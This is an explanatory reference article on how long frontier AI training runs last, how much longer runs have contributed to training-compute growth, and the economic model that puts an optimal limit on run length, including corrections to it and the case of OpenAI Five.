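# How long frontier AI training runs can get, and what that means for growth in training compute

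## How much longer training runs have become, and how much compute growth that explains

A training run is the continuous process of fitting one AI model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to a body of data. For a large language model, this takes thousands of specialized chips weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations on real numbers (FLOP) it performs. Models with more training compute have generally performed better, so forecasts of AI progress often start from how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It attributes this growth to more chips, faster chips and longer runs.

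Run length is the wall-clock time from the start of a training run to its end. Most public figures on it come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large database of AI models. These figures cover final runs, which produce a released model. Developers spend much more on earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about $500 million of it on final runs. A 90-day run can therefore be the last stage of a much longer project.

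### Time as a factor of compute

Four quantities multiply to give the compute of a run, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that a chip could perform under ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

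Meta's Llama 2-70B, a language model from 2023, is a well-documented example. According to Epoch AI, Meta used 1.72 million chip-hours to train it, equivalent to running about 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 72 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so at 40% utilization the training run used 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated without hardware data, by counting six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. For 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% above the first estimate.

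Forecasters who extrapolate a trend in training compute also extrapolate all four factors in the identity, usually without saying so. Such extrapolations have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI projected compute forward from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 4x a year and got 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. It estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the listed run length rose from 15 days for GPT-3 to 95 days for GPT-4. In 15 days, GPT-4's chips at the same utilization would have reached only about a third of the projected compute.

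Some of the factors behind compute growth cannot keep growing. A developer at 40% utilization can gain a factor of 2.5 at most, which is less than total training compute now grows in a single year. Training time has no such fixed limit, and longer runs are attractive because they add compute without more chips or power. Still, Epoch AI argues that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, and projects that frontier runs would reach that length around 2027. If that is roughly right, a forecaster should treat run length separately from the rest of the trend, which requires knowing how much it has contributed so far.

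### The decomposition since 2018

Epoch AI estimated how much each factor, including the length of training runs, contributed to compute growth in frontier models. Frontier models here are those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Epoch fitted an exponential trend to each factor from 2018 on, and repeated the fit on 500 random resamplings of the models to see how much the estimated slopes varied. The factors' growth rates multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of those logarithms.

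| Quantity | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Natural logarithm | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x (1.36–1.48) | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50–1.91) | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x (1.37–1.71) | 0.43 | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.65x | 1.29 | |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x (3.74–4.62) | 1.43 | |

Longer training runs thus account for about a third of the growth in training compute (0.43 of 1.29), more than faster chips do.

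The product of the three slopes, 3.65x, is less than the 4.17x that Epoch found for compute itself. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data. A developer may publish the number of chips but not the duration, or the reverse, so each slope comes from a somewhat different set of models. This explanation holds up, because the logarithmic slopes add up exactly to the slope of the product when all the trend lines are fitted to the same models. When Epoch multiplied the three quantities for the models where it had all of them, the product grew by 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x.

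This does leave the "third" a bit soft, since the gap has to belong to some factor or other. If all of it belonged to time, the share would be 39%; if none did, 30%. (Both percentages are calculations from Epoch's slopes and not figures that Epoch published.)

The other checks change little. Epoch repeated the analysis with the top 5 and the top 15 models and found no statistically significant differences, although the number of chips seemed to matter more in the top 5, with a share of 48% rather than 40%. Starting the data in 2017 or 2019 also gave similar results, except that chip speed grew 1.6x a year in the data from 2017. Utilization is missing from the table because Epoch had estimates for only 22 models. In those models, utilization rose about 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x, and would have explained about 7% of the growth.

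### Three trends in run length

The 1.53x rate is easy to confuse with two other estimates of growth in run length. Epoch AI finds that run length grew only 1.2x a year across all notable models since 2010, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model. For frontier language models since 2020, it finds growth of 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x, based on 38 models that were each among the five largest at release.

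The rate is slow because the "notable" category includes many small models, which can qualify through citations or historical importance. U-Net, an influential image model from 2015, trained for ten hours, and Octo-Base, a robotics model from 2024, trained for fourteen. Nobody had a reason to make these runs longer. A frontier sample excludes such models. It also selects for long runs to some extent, because a long run is one way to get into the top five or ten.

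The 1.4x and 1.53x estimates may not really differ. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, and their samples differ in starting year, cutoff and whether they include anything besides language models. The 1.4x estimate seems the better choice for a forecast about large language models because it describes that population.

The choice does affect how much of the compute growth longer runs explain, though. If compute grows 5x a year and run length grows 1.4x a year, longer runs explain ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 0.34 / 1.61, or 21% of the growth. This is again a calculation from published rates, and it is rough because the 5x trend includes models whose training duration nobody outside the developer knows. Epoch AI quotes the one-third figure from the 2018 decomposition. The data probably can't support an estimate more precise than between a fifth and a third.

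### The disclosed durations

The order in which things happened matters here, and a trend line hides it. The table below therefore lists every language model above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for which Epoch AI gives a run length, along with four large ones from before GPT-4. The last column is calculated by dividing compute by days, which leaves the combined effect of the number of chips, their speed and their utilization.

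| Model (developer) | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 2.1 × 10²² |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft, Nvidia) | Oct 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 | 2.7 × 10²² |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Dec 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 | 1.7 × 10²² |
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
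| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | Sep 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 2.1 × 10²² |
| Amazon Titan (Amazon) | Sep 2023 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MegaScale (ByteDance, Peking University) | Feb 2024 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 21 | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
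| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | Jun 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |

Training compute rose eightfold in the two years from GPT-3 to PaLM. Run length more than quadrupled while compute per day less than doubled, so longer runs explain most of that growth. Runs had reached about three months by GPT-4, and the largest ones stayed near that length. All six models above 10²⁵ FLOP trained for between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but trained for slightly fewer days. If run length had kept growing at 1.4x a year from GPT-4's 95 days, a model published in February 2025 would have trained for about 180 days.

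The 1.4x is an average over a steep rise and a flat stretch, so I'd be wary of extrapolating it as though runs were still lengthening at that pace.

Training compute grew by about 4.3x a year between GPT-4 and Grok 3, close to the long-run rate, even though training runs did not get longer. All of that growth came from more and faster chips. The estimate is based on only two models, and a different pair would give a different number.

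Training times varied widely among models of the same period that used less compute. Amazon Titan trained for 48 days and MegaScale for 21, while Falcon-180B took 180, far longer than anything else in the table. Falcon's developer, a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, used about a tenth as much compute per day as GPT-4's training run and trained for almost twice as long, so it seems to have made up for a smaller cluster by training longer. Smaller models sometimes follow the same pattern. For example, BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, took 117 days in 2022 with about as much compute as GPT-3.

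Several of the durations behind the plateau are approximate. Epoch AI says its compute estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reporting about the duration and hardware, and uses it as an example of a "speculative" entry, the lowest of its three confidence grades. Values such as 90 and 100 days also look like rounded estimates rather than logged durations. Errors of a few weeks would not matter much, since the alternative to a plateau is a run of six months, but the pattern depends on a handful of models over two years.

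There is very little data on training times after early 2025. The newest language models in Epoch AI's table are Grok 3 and LG's EXAONE 4.0, published in July 2025. EXAONE 4.0 trained for 133 days but used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, charts training times from a February 2026 snapshot of Epoch's database and labels two later models, GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Neither comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. According to the report, developers no longer disclose training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from those three companies.

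Data are missing on more than run length. Epoch AI has a training time for 558 of the 3,731 models in its database (15%) and a utilization figure for 63. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they publish and found training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly scored companies may explain part of that fall, but some developers did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. Epoch reports training hardware for only 38% of closed notable models, according to *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026).

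Outsiders can still roughly estimate training compute without the developer's help. Epoch AI gives low-precision figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5, and it inferred Gemini 1.5 Pro's compute from benchmark scores. No similar method works for duration, because 50,000 chips running for 200 days could produce the same benchmark score as 100,000 running for 100 days. Compute estimates therefore continue, but the breakdown into factors such as duration and number of chips mostly ends in early 2025.

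Epoch AI counts every phase of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text, but excludes time spent on a base model that the developer had already published. A newer reasoning model built on last year's base model would therefore be listed with only the weeks of additional training, making its run look short.

Total training compute is growing 5x a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The rate is fitted to the whole period since 2020, so a change in the past year would barely affect it. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

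## Why waiting for better chips and algorithms limits a run's length

For a given finish date, a longer training run has to start earlier. A developer can start now, with today's chips and methods, or wait and start with better ones. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) models this choice as a small optimization problem. Epoch AI's updated estimate, that runs beyond about nine months stop making sense, comes from the same model.

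### The basic model

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum of money and a deadline T. It picks a start date S, spends all the money on chips that day and runs them until T. What it can buy depends on price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, which grows exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ exp(g_H t)

Here g_H is the growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiplier. A run that starts at S uses the chips of that date for a time T − S, so each dollar yields

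F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises H(S) and lowers T − S. The derivative of F with respect to S is H(S) × [g_H(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g_H. This is the optimal run length, L.

Starting a day later means using chips that are better by a fixed percentage, whatever the length of the run, but it also takes a day off the run. That day is a small share of a ten-year run and a large share of a one-month run. The gain and the loss balance when the run lasts 1/g_H, so the best length depends only on how fast chips improve, and not on the deadline, the budget or the initial price of chips.

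The estimate of how fast hardware improves comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, doubled every 2.46 years there, so g_H = ln 2 / 2.46 = 0.281 and the optimal run length is L = 3.55 years. The result depends somewhat on the choice of chips. Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for processors common in machine learning and every 2.95 years for the best ones available each month, which would make the optimal lengths 3.0 and 4.3 years (calculated from the published doubling times).

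Sevilla and colleagues illustrate the model with a $1 billion budget, a 2030 deadline and chips that delivered 6.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 2022. Ignoring utilization, a run that starts in mid-2026 performs about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the deadline. A run that starts at the beginning of 2022 performs 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, despite having more than twice the training time, and one that starts at the beginning of 2029 performs 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

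The argument is older than large AI models. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* when an astronomer with a big calculation should delay buying a computer. They fixed the amount of work and looked for the earliest finish, whereas the 2022 model fixes the finish and looks for the most work. Both give the same best run length. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, that length is 18 / ln 2, or 26 months. A job that would take 41 months on today's machine finishes about three months sooner if its owner waits a year, buys a new machine and computes for 26 months. A job that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes soonest if it starts at once.

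The analysis assumes a fixed deadline, though developers often let release dates slip. Sevilla and colleagues argue that the result holds even if nobody plans around a deadline. Many labs start runs at different times, and the largest new model in any given quarter should come from the lab whose run length was closest to the optimum. Labs with much longer or shorter runs fall behind. Sevilla and colleagues therefore treat L as an upper bound for impressive models, not as a prediction of what each developer will do.

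### Rising budgets and better algorithms

A limit of three and a half years would hardly constrain anyone, because the largest runs with known durations took about three months. The limit gets shorter, and so more relevant, when other things also improve during the wait.

A developer that waits may have a larger budget as well as better chips. An earlier estimate found that the compute of large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, which is a growth rate of about 1.31 per year. Subtracting g_H = 0.281 for chip price-performance leaves g_I = 1.03 for investment, equivalent to budgets growing 2.8x a year. If the developer buys all its chips at the start of the run, S, compute at the deadline, T, is proportional to exp((g_H + g_I)S) × (T − S). This has the same form as before with a larger growth rate, so the run length that maximizes compute is L = 1/1.31 years, or 9.1 months.

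Better algorithms have a similar effect, because a later run gets more out of each operation. The estimate of this effect relies on Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which tracked how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell. The baseline was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 whose top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. By 2019 a newer design, EfficientNet-b0, reached that accuracy with 44 times less compute. Over seven years, this gives g_S = ln 44 / 7 = 0.541. Combining this with better chips, and holding the budget fixed, gives L = 1/0.822 = 1.22 years, or 14.6 months. With all three forces and no new chips after the start, L = 1/1.85 years, or 6.5 months.

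Sevilla and colleagues call the rate of algorithmic progress the biggest uncertainty in their model. The 44x improvement comes from image classification and depends on how long the original AlexNet trained. The last part of that training added almost nothing to its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 of the 90 passes through the data, the improvement would have been 30x. That would lengthen the limit only from 14.6 months to about 15.6, because the error is averaged over seven years. A bigger worry is that language models may improve at a different pace, and faster progress would shorten the limit. Hernandez and Brown found faster gains in machine translation and in the games Go and Dota, and Sevilla and colleagues suspect that some kinds of algorithmic progress have been faster than they estimated.

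### Adding chips during the run

So far we have assumed that the developer buys all its hardware on the first day. It could instead save the state of the model, connect new chips and continue training. The paper calls this hardware swapping, although in its equation the old chips keep working until the deadline, so the developer adds chips rather than replacing them.

With a fixed budget, swapping changes nothing, because there is one best moment to spend the money. With a rising budget it matters a great deal. Let I(t) be the money available by time t and I′(t) the rate at which new money arrives. If the developer spends everything it has at S and every later dollar on arrival, the run's total compute is

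F(S) = H(S) I(S)(T − S) + ∫ H(u) I′(u)(T − u) du, with u running from S to T

The first term is the compute from the chips the run starts with, and the integral is the compute from chips bought later. Differentiating the first term gives H(S)I(S) × [(g_H + g_I)(T − S) − 1], as in the case without swapping. Differentiating the integral gives −H(S)I(S) × g_I(T − S). Adding the two derivatives cancels the g_I terms, so the optimal run length is again 1/g_H, or 3.55 years.

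Suppose a developer has $1 billion now and will receive another $1.8 billion over the next year. If it can't add chips mid-run, a run started today can't use the $1.8 billion, which is a strong reason to wait. If it can add chips, it can spend the later money on the same chips on the same dates whether or not the run has started, so the only benefit of waiting is that it can buy better hardware with the first $1 billion.

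The limit on a run's length changes again if the developer has to settle on its algorithm at the start. A model's architecture and training method are harder to replace halfway through a run than its chips. A commenter on the forum version of *The longest training run* gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI kept changing the system's design during a long run, then trained a second version from scratch with the final design. With only 20% as much training, the second version beat the first in 98% of games.

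With the algorithm fixed at S, the developer maximizes A(S) × F(S), where A grows at g_S. Starting later gives the run a better algorithm, which raises the value of all its compute, including the work of chips the developer has yet to buy. The delay loses only some working time on the first chips. The more money arrives later, the more compute an early start would tie to an outdated algorithm, so rising budgets again favor shorter runs, but for a different reason.

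Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation that the authors added in May 2026:

[1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)] g_H L + [g_S g_I/(g_I + g_H)²] × [exp((g_I + g_H)L) − 1] = 1

It has no algebraic solution, but it is easy to check numerically. With the article's growth rates it becomes

0.397 L + 0.324 × [exp(1.311 L) − 1] = 1

At L = 0.849 years, the first term is 0.337 and the second is 0.663. They add up to 1, which confirms the published answer of 10.2 months. The equation also gives the right results in simpler cases: L is 1/g_H when algorithms don't improve, and 1/(g_H + g_S) when budgets don't grow. It also implies that chips added after the start do about 40% of the computation in a run of the optimal 10.2 months.

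### Which number to quote

The article's headline limit of 14 to 15 months counts better chips and better algorithms, which together give 14.6 months, but leaves out rising budgets. The reasoning seems to have been that a developer can add chips mid-run, so rising budgets don't limit a run's length. Epoch AI's 2025 re-estimate leaves budgets out for the same reason. The May 2026 equation shows that this reasoning fails when the algorithm stays fixed. Under the article's own inputs, the limit with all three forces and swapping is 10.2 months, about four months shorter than the headline limit.

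| What improves during the wait | Chips added mid-run? | Optimal length | Superseded figure still in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makes no difference | 3.55 years | |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months | |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.55 years | |
| Chips and algorithms | Makes no difference | 14.6 months | |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | No | 6.5 months | 2.52 months; "less than 3 months" |
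| Chips, budgets and algorithms | Yes | 10.2 months | 1.2 years |

The old figures remain because the article was corrected in stages. A September 2022 correction fixed the scenario with better chips and rising budgets. A June 2023 correction fixed the scenario with all three forces, which had used 3.84 for budget growth instead of 1.03, and changed its result from 2.52 months to 6.5. The swapping case with better algorithms was corrected on 18 May 2026.

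The surrounding text is out of date. The article's opening summary still puts the limit at less than 3 months without swapping and less than 1.2 years with it, and its conclusion still gives a range that starts at 2.5 months. The article also describes budgets as growing about an order of magnitude faster than price-performance, although 1.03 is less than four times 0.281. The forum copy of *The longest training run* is even more out of date, since its scenario table still lists 2.52 months and the only correction it mentions is from 2022. Anyone who cites a limit of two or three months from this work is probably repeating the arithmetic error.

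### Growth in run length makes the limit too short

The estimate of budget growth has a bias that none of the corrections addressed. The paper gets this estimate by subtracting growth in price-performance from growth in training compute. But compute also grows because runs get longer, so the estimate counts some of the growth from longer runs as growth in budgets. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote but doesn't correct for it, on the grounds that training lengths in a few data points seemed to rise linearly and the effect was probably small.

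It looks larger with the data now available. Epoch AI's figure of 1.2x a year for all notable models corresponds to a growth rate of 0.18, and its figure of 1.53x a year for frontier models since 2018 corresponds to 0.43. Subtracting these rates lowers g_I from 1.03 to 0.85 and 0.60, respectively. Slower budget growth means less reason to wait, so every limit that includes budgets gets longer. The calculations below keep the article's other inputs.

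| Scenario | As published | Run length grows 1.2x a year | Run length grows 1.53x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and budgets, none added mid-run | 9.1 months | 10.6 months | 13.6 months |
| All three forces, none added mid-run | 6.5 months | 7.2 months | 8.4 months |
| All three forces, chips added mid-run | 10.2 months | 10.7 months | 11.6 months |

The correction changes the result for the scenario with swapping by less than a month and a half, so "somewhat under a year" is still accurate. The authors expected the opposite error, that their figures would be too long, because uncertainty about future progress and the option of renting chips both favour shorter runs. They did not estimate the size of either effect.

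### How much a run loses by missing the optimum

An optimum can be sharp or flat, and for a forecast this matters about as much as where it lies. In the scenarios without swapping, the growth rates simply add up to a total g, and the compute available by the deadline is proportional to L × exp(−gL). Dividing by its value at the optimum gives the relative yield of a run of any length:

relative yield = x exp(1 − x), where x = gL

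Here x is the run's length as a multiple of the optimal length. The yields below follow directly from this formula.

| Length relative to the optimum | Relative yield | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.65 | 35% |
| One half | 0.82 | 18% |
| Equal | 1.00 | 0% |
| One and a half times | 0.91 | 9% |
| Double | 0.74 | 26% |
| Triple | 0.41 | 59% |

The case with swapping and a fixed algorithm needs a numerical calculation, but the result is similar. A run half the optimal length loses 16%, and a run twice the optimal length loses 22%.

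These penalties are small in a field where training compute grows several-fold a year. In the scenario with all three forces and no added chips, the best run length is 6.5 months. A developer that trains for 13 months instead ends up with as much quality-adjusted compute as a 6.5-month run would have delivered by a deadline two months earlier. A developer with another reason to train for longer, such as a cluster that it can't expand, might well accept that. The limit is therefore a soft one. The penalty rises slowly with run length, and a run loses most of its potential only at about three times the optimal length.

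Short runs can also lose little, depending on the scenario. A 90-day run like Grok 3's loses 21% if the optimum is 6.5 months, 39% if it is 10.2 months with swapping, and 55% if it is 14.6 months.

The flatness also weakens the argument that competition will select labs with near-optimal run lengths. That argument works best when labs have similar amounts of hardware. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used nearly five times as much compute per day as Mistral Large, which came out almost three months later. An advantage that large would outweigh the loss from training for three times the optimal length, so the lab with the largest model in a given quarter may simply be the one with the most chips.

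## Whether real training runs follow this logic

If developers weigh training time against better chips, their past runs should show it. In spring 2023 a student from the Harvard AI Safety Team, with mentors at Epoch AI, looked for signs of this in Epoch's data. The student started with 746 training runs and dropped all but 95, mostly because the others had no recorded length.

The longest of the 95 training runs lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeded the model's strictest limit, which a newer estimate of algorithmic progress had lowered to 5.4 months, but was shorter than the other limits, which start at 9.1 months. As the student pointed out, falling within those limits is weak evidence for the model, because many other theories would also predict runs shorter than nine months.

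The evidence about chips looked worse for the model. The average run used chips that were 2.54 years old, which by the student's estimate halved the computing speed each dollar bought. Later runs didn't reliably use newer chips. Within any given year, longer runs didn't use worse chips, as they should have if developers traded chip quality for time. The only exception was 2016, which had just four runs. Longer runs also got far more compute per dollar, and among runs of over 100 hours, length explained 85% of the variation in compute per dollar. The student was more than 95% confident that the model misdescribed how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that it would continue to do so.

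That conclusion is probably right, but the last correlation doesn't support it. The student estimated compute from the chips' peak speed at 30% utilization and charged each run the full purchase price of its chips, even if it used them for a week. The number of chips then cancels out:

compute per dollar = 0.3 × (peak speed / price) × run length

Run lengths in the sample span several orders of magnitude, which largely explains the strong correlation with length. The student admitted that the correlation was unsurprising, but still took it to mean that developers could have gained by training longer. They could have, but the model also predicts that gain for runs this short. With a fixed deadline and a fixed budget, making a run 1% longer raises its compute per dollar by (1 − g_H L)%. For a 90-day run that is 0.93%, so compute per dollar would rise almost in proportion to length even if every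 developer faced exactly the trade-off in the model.

The missing trade-off between length and chip quality is weak evidence for a similar reason. Stretching a run from one month to six, with the same finish date, means starting five months earlier, on chips that are about 11% worse. An 11% difference would be very hard to see in a few dozen runs a year whose chips varied so much in age. (These two calculations are not the student's.)

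The age of the chips is better evidence, but also ambiguous. If everyone used chips that were two and a half years old, waiting a year would still get them chips a year newer, and the limit would stay the same. Later runs didn't reliably use newer chips, which is a bigger problem because waiting may then gain nothing. However, most of the sample was far from the frontier. The student repeated the analysis for runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, but GPT-4 used about 200,000 times that much. The cost comparisons also left out every run on Google's TPU chips, which Google rents out but doesn't sell.

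The most direct evidence comes from members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, who said they don't plan around future hardware and algorithms because both are too hard to predict.

Someone at Epoch AI later replied to the test and conceded much of this, writing that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The author still expected a limit of about a year to be "roughly binding" while hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

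This is a reasonable defence of the limit. Very long runs can be a bad idea even if developers never calculate an optimum. But the defence gives no reason to expect run lengths to rise until they reach the limit. If the disadvantage of releasing late keeps runs at three months, they could stay there indefinitely. Breakdowns may also keep runs short. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of OPT, a Meta language model, whose developers couldn't train for more than a day or two at a time without a failure that someone had to fix by hand.

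### Chips, rent and deadlines

In the model, chips improve a little every day, but manufacturers actually release a new generation every year or two. Most runs are too short to span a release, so a developer who delays by a month will usually get the same chips. Sevilla and colleagues reply that these jumps would change the optimal length only sometimes, and then by a few months. Epoch AI also expects the jumps to make little difference to its 2025 estimate of an 8.6-month limit, which is based on algorithms improving 3x a year and price-performance improving 1.35x a year.

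Neither source shows a calculation, but a simple one is possible. Suppose price-performance jumps by 1.82x every two years, the same average rate, while algorithms improve smoothly and the budget is fixed. Between releases, waiting helps only because algorithms improve, and the best length is 1/ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. If a new chip comes out less than 10.9 months before the deadline, the developer should start on release day, unless that leaves less than about three months to train. The best length therefore varies between 3 and 11 months, depending on how long before the deadline the chip comes out. So Epoch is right that jumps don't raise the limit much, but they do make the limit a poor guide to how long any particular run should be.

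The model also charges the full price of the chips to one run, as the 2023 test did, but a developer can use them afterwards to train the next model or serve customers. Buying chips shortly before the deadline is therefore much less wasteful than the model implies. Epoch AI answers that developers face an opportunity cost whenever they buy chips, since they could have waited for better ones. That argument works for deciding when to buy chips, but not for deciding how long to train on a cluster the developer already owns, because waiting wouldn't improve its chips. Better algorithms are still a reason to wait, and with Epoch's inputs they alone again give a limit of 10.9 months. That limit then depends entirely on algorithmic progress, the least certain of the inputs.

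Renting chips favors shorter runs, because a developer can wait until close to the deadline and then train briefly on a huge number of the newest chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't apply if the run needs only a small part of the capacity for rent. They set this case aside because they are interested in the largest runs, which no rental market could supply so easily.

Short, wide runs also face a technical limit, because adding chips doesn't speed up training in proportion. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this while building OpenAI Five. Early in training, the system reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times as fast when they used about eight times as much data per step and proportionally more hardware. The faster run therefore needed about three times as much compute for the same result.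 They suspected that the speedup would be larger later in training, so this figure may overstate the extra compute needed for a full run.

That leaves the fixed deadline, which Sevilla and colleagues defend by arguing that competition selects labs with near-optimal run lengths. The argument depends on the models with the most compute also being the most impressive, and recent models don't fit that pattern very well. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used more without clearly beating the best competitors. Evidently a lab can lead without the largest training run, so it can also lead without choosing the best run length.

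Still, OpenAI seems to have had something close to a deadline for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks that competition, especially from Anthropic's better coding models, left OpenAI too little time for a larger pretraining run of several months. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI instead focused on post-training a smaller model, using the later stages of training that shape behaviour and reasoning. This case doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. The time pressure fits the assumptions of the run-length model, but OpenAI responded by changing the kind of training rather than adjusting the start date of one long run.

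### Improving a run midway

Some version of the limit still holds under all of these objections. A more serious objection is that a developer can start now and still use better methods later. It can save a run, move it to new chips, change the training method and continue. The previous calculations already allow for new chips. If the developer can also switch to new algorithms during a run, much of the reason to wait disappears.

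How much depends on how completely the run can absorb them. Suppose a developer can apply every improvement to the rest of the run as soon as it appears. Work done before an improvement still has its old, lower value. With a fixed budget, the run's quality-adjusted compute is H(S) times the integral of A(u) from S to T, and setting the derivative to zero gives

L = ln(1 + g_S/g_H) / g_S

With Epoch's 2025 inputs, the limit for a run that fully absorbs algorithmic progress is 16.8 months, about twice the 8.6 months for a run with a fixed algorithm. If the run can absorb progress at only half the normal rate, the limit is about 11 months. (These figures are this reference's own calculations from Epoch's inputs.) Even perfect upgrading leaves a limit, because starting early still means spending the first budget on old chips and the first months of training on old methods.

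OpenAI Five is the best documented attempt to train this way. Epoch AI lists it at 296 days, the longest run in its table. It was also near the frontier, since only DeepMind's AlphaStar used more compute among the models in the table published by the end of 2019. Berner and colleagues date the run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, which is 296 days, but they say it trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions.

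This very likely explains why the 2023 test found a maximum of only six months. Its longest run dates from 2019, and 180 days is exactly 4,320 hours. In calendar time, the same run lasted 9.7 months, which also exceeded the model's 9.1-month limit. A developer deciding whether to wait has to think in calendar time, but a run accumulates compute only on the days it trains.

OpenAI kept the run going with a method the team called surgery. More than twenty times, engineers edited the saved network so that it could accept new inputs or take a new shape while playing about as well as before, and then resumed training. The number of machines also changed, by up to a factor of about three. Surgery let the team adopt a new version of the game eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions. Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining from scratch after each of twenty major changes would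 have taken 40 months, although they say they would have made fewer changes in that case.

The team then trained a new version from scratch, called Rerun, which beat OpenAI Five with a fifth of the compute. Rerun used 150 petaFLOP/s-days, against about 770 for OpenAI Five (one petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill. The paper gives Rerun's training time as two months, but the dates it lists, 18 May to 12 June 2019, are less than four weeks apart.

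The patched model took up new methods, but not nearly as well as one trained from scratch. Much of its compute had gone into designs that OpenAI later dropped, and something from those early stages seems to have held it back. This supports the run-length model's assumption that a run is more or less stuck with the methods it starts with.

OpenAI still had reason to train OpenAI Five rather than wait and train only Rerun. The team learned what the final design should be by running OpenAI Five, and Berner and colleagues say that Rerun would have been impossible without it. They see little need for surgery when developers understand the task from the start. Language model developers are somewhere between these two cases. They test most changes on smaller models first, but new methods still turn up during a long run. The fivefold saving shouldn't be applied to language models, because it comes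 from a single comparison, in a game, with a task that kept changing.

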